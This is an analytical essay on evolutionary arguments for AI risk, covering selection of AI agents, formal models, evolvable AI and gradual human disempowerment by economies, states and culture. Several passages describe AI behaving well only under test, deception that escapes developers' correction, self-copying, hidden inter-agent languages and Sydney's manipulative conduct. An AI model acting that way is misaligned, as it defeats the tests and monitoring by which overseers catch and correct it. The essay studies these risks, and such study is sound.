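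The car industry illustrates both possibilities. Boudry and Friederich mention that cars have become safer for their occupants. But diesel fumes mostly harm other people, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. The company had competitors and a regulator, and it fully controlled what its cars did. Competition therefore seems good at breeding traits that buyers want and can check, but bad at breeding traits that protect everyone else, unless the law compensates for this.

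### Agents that know when someone is watching

Hendrycks also answers that artificial selection works poorly on agents that know when people are watching them. A poisonous potato is just as poisonous in a laboratory as on a plate, but an AI that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. People would then copy an agent they would have rejected if they had seen all of its behaviour.

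Boudry and Friederich consider this close to circular. An agent has a reason to hide selfish motives only if it already has some, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian process would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing the trait and selecting effectively against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

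This reply succeeds against the claim that selection would turn honest AIs into schemers just because schemers do well in tests. Something else, such as a flaw in training, would have to produce the first schemer. The reply is less of a problem for Hendrycks's wider argument that competition spreads bad traits whatever their origin.

The rejoinder also assumes that deception begins with a motive, but Boudry later gave an example of deception without one in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). Boudry writes that a moth with deceptive markings has no idea what it is doing. Predators caught the moths that were easier to recognise, and the others left more descendants. Developers who tested AIs and retrained the ones that failed could have the same effect. An agent whose looseness happened not to show up in the tests would survive unchanged, and people would go on copying it.

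In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), Boudry described this process in pests and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The individuals best at evading people's efforts to destroy them are the ones that reproduce. Nobody thinks the bacteria had to be selfish first in a sense that would make this explanation circular.

Boudry answers that the future numbers of a moth's genes depend on whether its markings work, while nothing about a language model's future spread depends on whether it deceives anyone after its release. This seems right for a single copy answering a single question, but less convincing for the model's design. If people prefer the more persuasive of two models, its developer has a reason to keep the methods that produced it, and other companies have a reason to imitate them. How often persuasive but false answers help a design spread in this way is an empirical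 question that neither the moth comparison nor the charge of circularity can settle.

### How much correction would be enough?

The illustration with loose and strict agents shows what breeding would have to achieve. With a 10% advantage, the loose share rose from 10% to 10.9% in one generation, and retraining one loose copy in eleven was slightly more than enough to cancel the gain. If developers retrain a fraction c of the loose copies, the new share is 10.9% × (1 − c), which is below 10% when c is more than about 8%.

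More generally, if p is the loose agents' share and s is their advantage (here 0.1), the share shrinks when

c > s × (1 − p) / (1 + s)

The required correction depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| Extra copies of each loose agent | Correction that holds the share at 10% | Correction that eliminates the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 30% | 33% |
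| 100% | 45% | 50% |

Eliminating the trait takes slightly more correction than holding it at 10%, because a rare loose agent competes almost entirely with strict ones, so it gets the full benefit of its advantage. With less correction than elimination requires, the population settles into a stable mix of loose and strict agents. If loose agents have a 10% advantage and developers correct a fraction c of them in each generation, the loose share settles at 1 − 11c, so correcting 5% would leave the population 45% loose.

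Hendrycks and his critics therefore disagree about the size of the Price equation's two terms, selection and changes made in copying. Boudry and Friederich expect bad traits to bring little advantage, or even a disadvantage, because people dislike them, and they expect developers to correct most of the bad traits that appear. Hendrycks expects bad traits to bring a substantial advantage and correction to be weak.

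Deception matters because developers can correct only the agents they catch. If their tests catch 40% of loose agents and retraining works half the time, they correct 20%, which is more than enough to offset a 10% advantage. If deception lowers the catch rate to 10%, they correct only 5%, which is too little.

With the same numbers, looseness could become hidden even if no agent means to hide it. Suppose one loose agent in a hundred happens to look strict in tests, so developers correct 20% of the ordinary loose agents in each generation but only 2% of the ones that look strict. The policy seems to work for about 25 generations, as the total loose share falls from 10% to about 1%. But by then most of the remaining loose agents are ones the tests miss. Their share of the population exceeds 10% after about 64 generations and eventually settles at 78%.

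This gives a possible reason for the gradual build-up that Boudry and Friederich thought nobody had justified. But it assumes that developers use the same tests for 64 generations. If a new test let them correct 10% of hidden agents instead of 2%, the trait would die out. The outcome depends on whether developers improve their tests faster than hidden agents multiply.

### Cowen's request for a model

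The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for this kind of reasoning within weeks of Hendrycks's paper. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments even though evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He found this hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's public estimate that the chance of doom was above 80%.

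Cowen wanted any such model to include two things, the first of which was human choice. People recommend and reproduce the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least for a while. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, any more than they want ruthless employees.

The second was contracts, which economists study as a way for a principal, such as an employer, to give an agent reasons to do what the principal wants. Cowen noted that if AIs are indifferent to risk, people might get the best possible result from them. If AIs dislike risk, they will do less than they should but still a fair amount. If they stop working, people will stop investing in them.

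Hendrycks takes human choice into account, since he and his colleagues expect people to favour cooperative AIs at first. But Cowen was right that the paper doesn't establish how strong that preference is or how long it might last. Cowen's point about contracts is weaker. Under the standard contract for an agent that is indifferent to risk, the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the project earns above it. An AI under that contract would need to own money, care about keeping it and be able to lose it. People would be giving the AI resources to keep it honest, and one of Hendrycks's worries is that AIs will accumulate resources.

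Formal models of human choice have since appeared. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AI programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line of descendants receives. Fitness in this model is that allocation, so people control selection but not which variants the programs design. The programs can differ greatly from their parents, rather than changing by small random mutations as animals do, and they never return to an earlier design.

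Harris shows that fitness need not rise, because a successful program might design poor successors. Fitness does rise to the highest level the programs can reach if that level is finite and every program has some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself. Harris next supposes that people allocate computing power partly because a program is really useful and partly because it has fooled them. If programs can score highly on both usefulness and deception at once, the averages of both rise to their maximum.

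This result bears on Cowen's first request, because people who choose the AIs that please them may get AIs that please them partly through deception. The model shows that human control of reproduction does not protect people by itself. Harris assumes that deception helps programs reproduce, so the model is not evidence that it does so in practice. He also leaves out people who learn from experience and change their criteria, which developers would have to do to defeat the hidden agents in the illustration. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human judges.

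*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a second model, with a more hopeful starting point. AIs that share the same technology may all fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. Selection can then favour helpful AIs even when helping slows their reproduction in the short run. But this requires that people accurately identify the helpful AIs and that AIs still need human support. The advantage can disappear if AIs become more autonomous, or so numerous that people's limited resources make little difference to any one of them. Even if selection still favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for people to survive.

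Neither model estimates how large these effects are in the real world, but they show what would have to be measured to find out, most importantly how accurately people can tell good AIs from ones that only seem good.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument about breeding reached a wider scientific audience in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper is about AIs whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on the major transitions in evolution, and the three think AI could bring about another. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In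 an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment that people do not control.

In his May response, Boudry welcomed this as much the same distinction he and Friederich had drawn between domestication and blind evolution. He agreed that an ecosystem of self-copying AIs would be dangerous but disagreed about how close it is. He argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that for now people control it.

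Replying to a reader of his blog, Boudry added that computer viruses and worms are a natural experiment. They have spread by themselves among billions of machines since the 1980s, and security companies have kept them in check without ever defeating them completely. This is some evidence that feral software would meet resistance. However, Boudry and Friederich's 2025 paper had listed most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they copy themselves without mutating. We therefore cannot learn much from their history about software that could rewrite itself.

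The journal printed a short version of Boudry's criticism in July, along with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding is risky, because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and a limited number of tests may never reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. They also think that a deceptive agent could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including copying itself with variations. The breeder scenario would then turn into the ecosystem scenario. They cite reports that AIs have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and they call for regulation before the danger is certain.

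Boudry repeats in his essay that dog breeders also judged dogs by their outward behaviour for thousands of years. The New England Skeptical Society (2026) points out in a blog post on the paper that this comparison is limited, because nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than people. A dog cannot work out what its breeder is looking for, but Boudry and Friederich accept that a highly intelligent AI might.

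Boudry's deeper disagreement is about goals. An animal has lasting drives, including one to stay alive, that it carries into every situation. In his view, an AI has only narrow targets that its makers gave it, and a language model that nobody is using will sit idle indefinitely. He thinks most stories about AI takeover attribute lasting drives to systems that have only narrow targets. This is a serious objection to predictions that AIs will crave power, but a weaker one to Hendrycks, whose definition of selfishness deliberately covers the liver fluke. Boudry himself observes that a virus can do great harm without wanting anything. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Müller and his co-authors had also proposed.

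The two sides therefore agree that feral AIs would be dangerous and that people should prevent them, but they have no agreed way to tell when a system is leaving human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to look for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
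3. It can vary them, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
4. Something, such as a market or a benchmark, rewards some variants over others.
5. It has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

The second, third and fourth properties are close to Lewontin's conditions, and ordinary commercial AI could meet them even if people approved every release. The first and fifth are more relevant to whether people still control reproduction. An agent that could rent a computer and install a modified copy of itself there could reproduce without a human breeder.

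## The 2025 argument: economies and states serve people because they need them

If people always decided which AIs to copy, and their tests caught every selfish one, Hendrycks's argument would be weak, but the 2025 argument would be almost as strong as it is now.

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other societal systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
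2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may be better than people at earning the rewards, which would increase the harm.
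5. Societal systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread, as when a rich industry lobbies for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could become unable to influence them, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Clickbait is an example of the fourth claim. David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released in January 2026. Viewers often regret the time they spend on clickbait. Producers know what they are making, but they lose their audience if they make something better. Giving each producer a perfectly obedient AI would not solve this, because the market would still reward the most effective clickbait.

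The July 2025 version, written for the ICML conference, makes the same argument in a different format. ICML limited the main text to eight pages and required position papers to include a section describing and answering opposing views, which the January version did not have. In the abstract, Kulveit and colleagues changed "human interests" to "human preferences" where they describe what societal systems serve. The two can differ, since a gambler may prefer to keep betting even when it is against his interests, but the argument works with either.

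### Steering a system and being needed by it

The second claim is central to the argument. Explicit control is when people deliberately steer a societal system, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it needs their work, taxes, loyalty or attention. A town's main employer might pay for a clinic, even if nobody has asked for one, because sick workers can't run its machines.

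Much explicit control works only because someone needs the people who exercise it. The dispatchers in the port could win better hours by striking because no freight moved without them. A boycott hurts a company only if the company needs its customers' money. Even elections rely on this to some extent, since a president who refused to leave office would need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence together, so people who lost the influence their jobs gave them could not count on their votes to make up for the loss.

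They also think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Every economy so far has needed workers, and every state has needed people to collect its taxes and fight its wars. Explicit control is easier to notice because some countries hold free elections and others don't. The claim that economies and states serve people because they need them is also hard to test. Researchers can compare states that need their people more with states that need them less, but they can't observe one that needs nobody.

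Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours reasons for thinking that being needed protects people more than being able to vote. North Koreans have almost no say in their government, but it still has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Countries have switched between monarchy and democracy, and between capitalism and socialism, and most people lived through the change because every kind of government needed a population. He would not be very scared of a government of machines if people were still indispensable to it, and would be much more scared of a human government that could do without them.

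His examples from Canada are more modest. He thinks public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the government ended them sooner because the economy needed people to go out. In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick banned people from walking in the woods because of the fire risk, but let industry keep operating there. The New Brunswick ban fits his argument well, because the province exempted the activity it needed. The lockdown example is less clear, since voters were tired of lockdowns too.

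But being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. Duvenaud says even the worst governments kill only a small fraction of their people, and mentions Cambodia as perhaps the most extreme case. But the Khmer Rouge, which needed Cambodians to grow rice, caused the deaths of roughly a fifth or more of them in under four years.

A narrower version of his claim is consistent with these examples. He says Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the most effective way to achieve growth. This version requires both that states need people and that treating people well is the best way to get what states need from them. AI could undermine the second condition even while states still needed workers, for instance by making it easy to watch everyone closely and punish anyone who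 slowed down.

### From lost wages to lost direction

People supply most of the economy's labour and most of its demand. According to the figures Kulveit and colleagues use, pay for work makes up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The two figures overlap because one divides GDP by who earns it and the other by who spends it. Most of what people spend is money they earned by working.

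If an AI can do a job for less, a firm needs fewer workers, and those it keeps have less bargaining power. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, so households have a smaller share of the money to spend, unless they receive it another way, such as from shares or the state. Firms respond by selling more to other firms, governments and whoever runs the AIs. For example, more of the economy's resources might go into chips and power stations, and less into homes and restaurants. Meanwhile, AIs make more of the decisions about what to build, so fewer people are in a position to notice the change or object to it.

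All of this could happen without workers becoming poorer at first. Total pay is GDP multiplied by labour's share of it. If GDP is 100 and labour's share is 60%, workers earn 60. If AI doubles GDP to 200 and halves labour's share to 30%, workers still earn 60, but all other income rises from 40 to 140. Total pay falls only if labour's share shrinks by a larger factor than GDP grows.

Economists usually doubt that people would become unemployable, because the amount of work is not fixed and two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This is called comparative advantage. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off operating while he types. Duvenaud accepts that people could, in principle, always find work at some wage.

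But the principle doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. The secretary has a job because the surgeon's hours are limited, whereas a firm that wants more typing from an AI can run another copy. If another copy costs 50 cents an hour, nobody has much reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Running a copy would cost more if computers or electricity were scarce, which would help human workers.

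Duvenaud adds that employing someone has costs beyond the wage. Even if the law allowed it, firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, because children are unreliable and need supervision. Firms might one day see adults the same way. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, agrees that this will probably happen eventually, but thinks machines might have to become far better than people first, so mass unemployment could take a long time to arrive.

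### Why firms would not simply keep their workers

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures on firms to replace people. The most direct is competition, which led the port's other haulage firms to copy the first one that installed an AI dispatcher. Duvenaud thinks competition would have this effect even if everybody in a society wanted to keep people in charge. Once machines operated more safely than human surgeons, a hospital that let a person operate would seem reckless, so concern for patients as well as cost would push hospitals to replace their surgeons.

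AI is also much easier to scale up, since a company can copy an AI far faster than a hospital can train a surgeon. This matters most when demand suddenly rises, because the firm that expands first gets the new customers.

Gaps in regulation can favour AI as well. Employers must follow rules on minimum pay, working hours and dismissal, and often pay a tax on wages, but few such rules apply to software. If a worker earns $50,000 and the payroll tax is 10%, employing the worker costs $55,000. The firm would save $2,000 by switching to an AI that costs $53,000, even though the AI costs more before tax. A government could remove this particular incentive by taxing both at the same rate.

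The fourth pressure is falling investment in human skills. If students, universities and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they will spend less on training people for it. Duvenaud says an investor would see little point in paying for human education if an automated alternative promised a better return. The expectation can be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose it takes ten years to train a good translator of legal contracts, and students stop enrolling because they expect AI to be better by then. If the AI turns out to be mediocre, clients will have to use it anyway, because few people will have learned the job.

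All four pressures act on the people who run firms, so they would be at least as strong if every AI were a copy of one honest, obedient model. They might be stronger, because managers would have fewer reasons not to trust it with more of the business.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

States also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gives people leverage that AI could remove. Governments raise much of their money by taxing what people earn and spend, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep people healthy and educated, because harming them would reduce tax revenue. Taxpayers can also demand something in return. But if most of the money came from taxes on AI profits, Kulveit and colleagues expect that the state would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

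A state needs soldiers and police as well, and they can refuse to act against the public. Duvenaud gives the example of a coup. If someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check whether it is true. The plotter has to persuade many commanders, any of whom might arrest him. But a few people with administrator access to a robot army would not have to persuade anyone, and the rest of the government might find it hard to tell who was in charge.

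Ordinary workers have some of the same power to disrupt. In 2022, Canadian truck drivers who objected to a vaccine requirement at the US border drove to the capital and sat there honking for weeks. Duvenaud's point is that they could make themselves heard because they had trucks, whether or not they were right. He expects such means of protest to be much easier for states to take away when machines do the driving.

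Finally, a government needs officials to carry out its decisions. A clerk can delay an unlawful order, a lawyer can object to it, and an engineer can resign or tell a newspaper. One refusal may not stop much, but a ruler who expects many has to be more careful. An AI that did exactly what its user asked would never refuse, so progress on making AIs obedient could make this problem worse by making them more useful to a dictator. Developers could instead train AIs to refuse unlawful orders, but then the developers, or whoever controlled them, would have great power over which orders the state could carry out.

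Elections might continue throughout. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely more and more on AI advisers, which could make them better at representing voters for a while. He also expects candidates to promise to protect jobs, then find they have no practical way to slow automation without falling behind other countries. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which countries built without asking their voters first. He says nobody ever held a referendum on them, but Swiss voters rejected a ban in 1962.

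Duvenaud argues that competition can change how states treat people, and he supports this with a history that he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate its citizens in the 1700s because large armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and badly armed peasants. The elites disliked the change, but military competition left them little choice. Duvenaud takes this as evidence that the same process could run in reverse. The example is better evidence about schooling than about democracy, because Prussia educated its soldiers without giving them a vote and remained an absolute monarchy for the whole century.

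### States that live on oil

No state has yet been funded mainly by AI profits, so Kulveit and colleagues use the rentier state as an analogy. A rentier state gets most of its income from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its people. A small workforce can produce the oil, so the government has less need to bargain with everyone else.

Duvenaud's example is Saudi Arabia. Many relatives of its princes have comfortable jobs with little work, but they have very little political freedom, and anyone who makes trouble for the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, will probably lose at least their job. Duvenaud contrasts this with Norway, where a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the oil wealth, at least in the short and medium term.

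Norway was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. Its contrast with Saudi Arabia suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a lot, which is hopeful for today's democracies. But Norway's government still depends on its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and they pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service. Saudi Arabia also needs human soldiers and engineers, though many of its workers are foreign. Oil money reduces a state's need for its people's taxes, while advanced AI could reduce its need for their taxes, work and military service all at once.

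Duvenaud also thinks that governments would have new reasons to restrict people's freedom. Suppose 30% or 40% of people had no job and lived on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Their main way to get richer would be to campaign for larger payments to their own group. He thinks no government of any party could tolerate constant protest on that scale. And if the total budget for payments were fixed, any group's gain would come at the expense of others, so people would have less reason to defend one another's right to campaign.

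Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people would lose political power just when they had more time for politics than ever, and AIs to help them. Duvenaud replied that this would make them such effective activists that the government would crack down. Wiblin still doubted that competition between countries would be strong enough to force a government to do this, especially while people had wealth and an interest in defending their rights. His doubt is reasonable, because a state made very rich by AI could afford to buy peace with higher payments, and Duvenaud doesn't show that repression would be cheaper.

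### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. At the start, people direct 90 units of spending a year and AIs direct 10. Spending counts as AI-directed if AIs decide on it and it doesn't go towards anything that people have asked for. Human-directed spending grows by 2% a year and AI-directed spending by 20%. After t years,

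people's share = (90 × 1.02^t) / (90 × 1.02^t + 10 × 1.20^t)

| Year | Human-directed spending | AI-directed spending | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 99 | 25 | 80% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
| 15 | 121 | 154 | 44% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

After 20 years, people spend about 49% more than they did at the start, but they direct only about 26% of total spending. AI-directed spending overtakes theirs during the fourteenth year. People would see no sign of this in their own budgets, which grow by 2% every year. Growth in the economy as a whole would rise from about 4% in the first year to nearly 15% in the twentieth.

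The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If AI-directed spending grew by only 5% a year, people would still direct about 83% of the total after 20 years. The result also depends on how much spending is independent of people. If a carmaker's AI orders steel for cars that people will buy, people are still directing that spending, and counting it as the AI's would overstate how far people's share had fallen.

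Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the early period would probably be very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and much better services, and might last a long time. He expects the danger to come later, when the economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or power, becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it.

With the same numbers, a relative loss could then become an absolute one. If the amount of land is fixed and people and AIs each spend a tenth of their budgets on renting it, total spending on land grows to about 5.2 times its original level in 20 years, and so does the rent per acre. People then spend 49% more on land but can rent only about 29% as much of it as before. Unlike the supply of land, the supply of many goods can grow as fast as demand, in which case prices would not rise and people would lose nothing.

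People who owned their land would not have to pay the rent, but Duvenaud points out that some people already defend property taxes because they encourage older people to leave houses larger than they need. He imagines a small group of people living in luxury on one acre. Others might come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish and the loss of influence would be global and permanent.

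Wiblin objected that by then people would surely have reached an agreement reserving part of the Earth for them, and that AIs could find far more land and energy in space. Duvenaud replied that such an agreement requires someone who can make promises on everyone's behalf. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the jungle, but without one, whoever lived next to it would always have a reason to clear a little more.

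He also admits that people might keep collecting some income from the machine economy forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. Relative disempowerment requires only that AI-directed spending grows faster than people's spending for long enough. Absolute disempowerment also requires that machines compete with people for something scarce, and that nobody protects people's share of it. A government could prevent absolute disempowerment by reserving enough land and electricity for people, however small their share of total spending became.

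## The 2025 argument: culture, and why one system may not rescue another

Whether a government would reserve land and electricity for people depends partly on what its citizens and officials value. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could change those values too. They treat culture as a third societal system, alongside the economy and the state, and their argument about it is explicitly Darwinian.

### Ideas that need people to carry them

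A cultural variant is an idea, practice, belief or value that competes with others to be copied. Variants easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. Recipes for the same soup differ, a daughter's recipe tends to resemble her mother's, and some recipes are copied more than others. Hendrycks applies the conditions to a population of AIs, whereas Kulveit and colleagues apply them to a population of ideas, which both people and AIs can carry.

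Until recently, every cultural variant needed human hosts. A belief that led its followers to die young or have no children tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-1800s and now have only a handful. So culture could drift a long way, but a variant that ruined everyone who held it was unlikely to survive.

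This was never a strong guardrail. A cultural variant can do its carriers great harm as long as they pass it on first. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries, and most smokers who die from smoking do so long after their friends have picked up the habit. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), which extends the 2025 argument about culture, calls the guardrail "weak but real".

Sahoo separates three jobs that AI could take over. It can produce culture, such as stories and songs. It can select culture, as recommendation algorithms already do when they decide what people see. It can also replace the people we talk and argue with, as AI companions and therapists do. The printing press spread ideas faster, but a person still had to write each book and another had to read it. If AIs did the writing, choosing and reading, a cultural variant could persist even if it badly harmed the people who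 carried it, or if no people carried it at all.

The researcher Tom Davidson is sceptical of much of the 2025 paper but thinks this is a great point. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he observes that cultural evolution has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A country that adopted a deadly creed would lose its workers and fall behind its neighbours. If machines did the work, the country could stay rich and well armed while the creed killed people.

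### What spreads, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two effects of AI on culture, one of which is a change in what is selected for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each follower of an exhausting fad recruits 0.8 new followers before giving it up, so the fad dwindles. If AI accounts that never tire recruit another 0.3 per follower, each follower is replaced by 1.1 others and the fad grows, even though it is as exhausting as before and people like it no better.

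The other effect is speed. AIs can produce and try out variants much faster than people can. If an average of 1.1 new followers replace each old one every round, a following grows to about 2.6 times its original size in ten rounds. Parents and doctors have a decade to notice the harm and warn others if a round takes a year, but only ten days if it takes a day. Speed could therefore do damage even if selection favoured the same things as before.

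But AI can also speed up the warnings. Faster cultural change is more dangerous only if harmful variants gain more from the speed than the remedies do, and the 2025 argument gives no strong reason to expect this in every case.

### The chatbot called Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or manipulative. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Nobody had designed this personality. Users who heard about it tried to bring it out and posted the results, journalists wrote about these conversations, and all this text could be used to train later models. Researchers then found they could easily get models from other companies to behave like Sydney.

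Kulveit and colleagues use the episode to show how a pattern of behaviour could pass from one AI to others through text. They accept that the harm was small. Sydney upset some users and embarrassed Microsoft, which soon limited the length of conversations.

The example is also weaker evidence of AI-made culture than it looks. Sahoo describes Sydney as a strain "propagated not by humans but by the AI training loop itself", but people provoked the behaviour, published it and chose the training text. A model that can imitate Sydney on request has learned about a famous character, as it has learned about Lady Macbeth. It would be more worrying if later models had behaved like Sydney unprompted.

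### When AIs pass ideas to one another

Experiments in 2026 tested transmission between AIs more directly. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) adapted the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. They gave a Google model a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI, a fresh copy of the same model. They ran 100 of these chains, each with 100 steps.

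On average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived (34%), and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but phrases expressing doubt, such as "likely to increase", usually disappeared almost immediately. Another test used ten texts that made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence. By the end, the range of confidence had shrunk by 87.5%, and all ten sounded moderately sure. When a text presented three views about data privacy, fewer than one survived on average. Human readers found the final texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

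In Price equation terms, all of this change came from copying and none from selection. Each text had exactly one successor, so no text could spread faster than another, and the covariance was zero. AIs could therefore change culture just by relaying it, even if people chose what to read as before. Extreme claims and strong emotions faded, which is not what one would expect from an argument that content will become ever more gripping. Minority views faded too, though. Each AI was told to share the important parts, which encouraged it to shorten the text, and a mixture of models might have preserved more.

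Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether an idea could get AI agents to spread it. They set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to promote. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over people. In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings, and the idea had to survive up to ten handovers. Some ideas spread in both settings and distracted agents from their work. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and giving an agent a brief warning in its instructions made it almost immune.

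In the second set-up, an idea that passes to a new agent with probability p at each meeting tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. If p is 25%, for example, each carrier would have to meet more than four.

Many of the ideas changed as they spread. One about American dominance ended up as a remark about the kind of computer the agents were running on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an idea could lose its original message and go on spreading just as well, as Darwinian theory would predict, since selection preserves whatever gets copied. But they had bred these ideas to spread, keeping the ones that spread best in each round. Their results therefore show what a determined person could do, and are weaker evidence of what would arise without deliberate effort. When they repeated the breeding on a copy of a social network, they failed to produce an idea that spread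 through posts alone. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

*GlossoGen* (2026) describes AI agents that invented their own languages, which new agents could then learn. Only strong models could develop a language, but weaker ones could learn it. This suggests that current models have the basic abilities for cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last. Agents might also use such languages to communicate in ways that people cannot monitor.

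The largest test outside a laboratory was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and written manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to work out how much of this came from people. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

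Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents influenced each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents barely adapted their posts to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and that no lasting leaders emerged. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, converged on the norms of their communities and objected when others broke them. Both could be right if agents picked up local conventions but kept to their own topics. Human owners might also have caused some of the apparent convergence.

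*Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 9.92% of posts as pro-human and only 0.47% as anti-human. However, the highest-scoring post, with 730,718 upvotes, was an anti-human manifesto. A Darwinian argument depends more on how well such posts spread than on how often agents write them. But the score is poor evidence of what agents favour, because Moltbook had so little security that people could post as any agent.

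### Who decides which culture pays

Davidson doubts that AI-made culture would turn against people while people still had most of the money. AIs might supply nearly everything we read and watch, but we would decide what to pay for. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. An ideology that favoured human extinction would also have to overcome a strong instinct to stay alive. This objection is serious because these pressures could still favour people even if AIs wrote everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people select among the algorithms themselves.

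However, culture shapes what people want to pay for. Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment is therefore hard to notice, because people whose values have drifted may not feel they have lost anything, as they would if they lost a job. Some evidence supports a mild version of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reviews work by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people repeatedly interacted with AI, and people did not realise how much the AI had contributed.

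A bias found in an experiment falls far short of a wish for something ruinous. Sahoo's argument is also hard to test, because if contentment can be a symptom of capture, nothing contented people say could count against the argument. Researchers would need signs of capture that depend less on taste, such as whether heavy users of AI companions lose friends or become ill more often.

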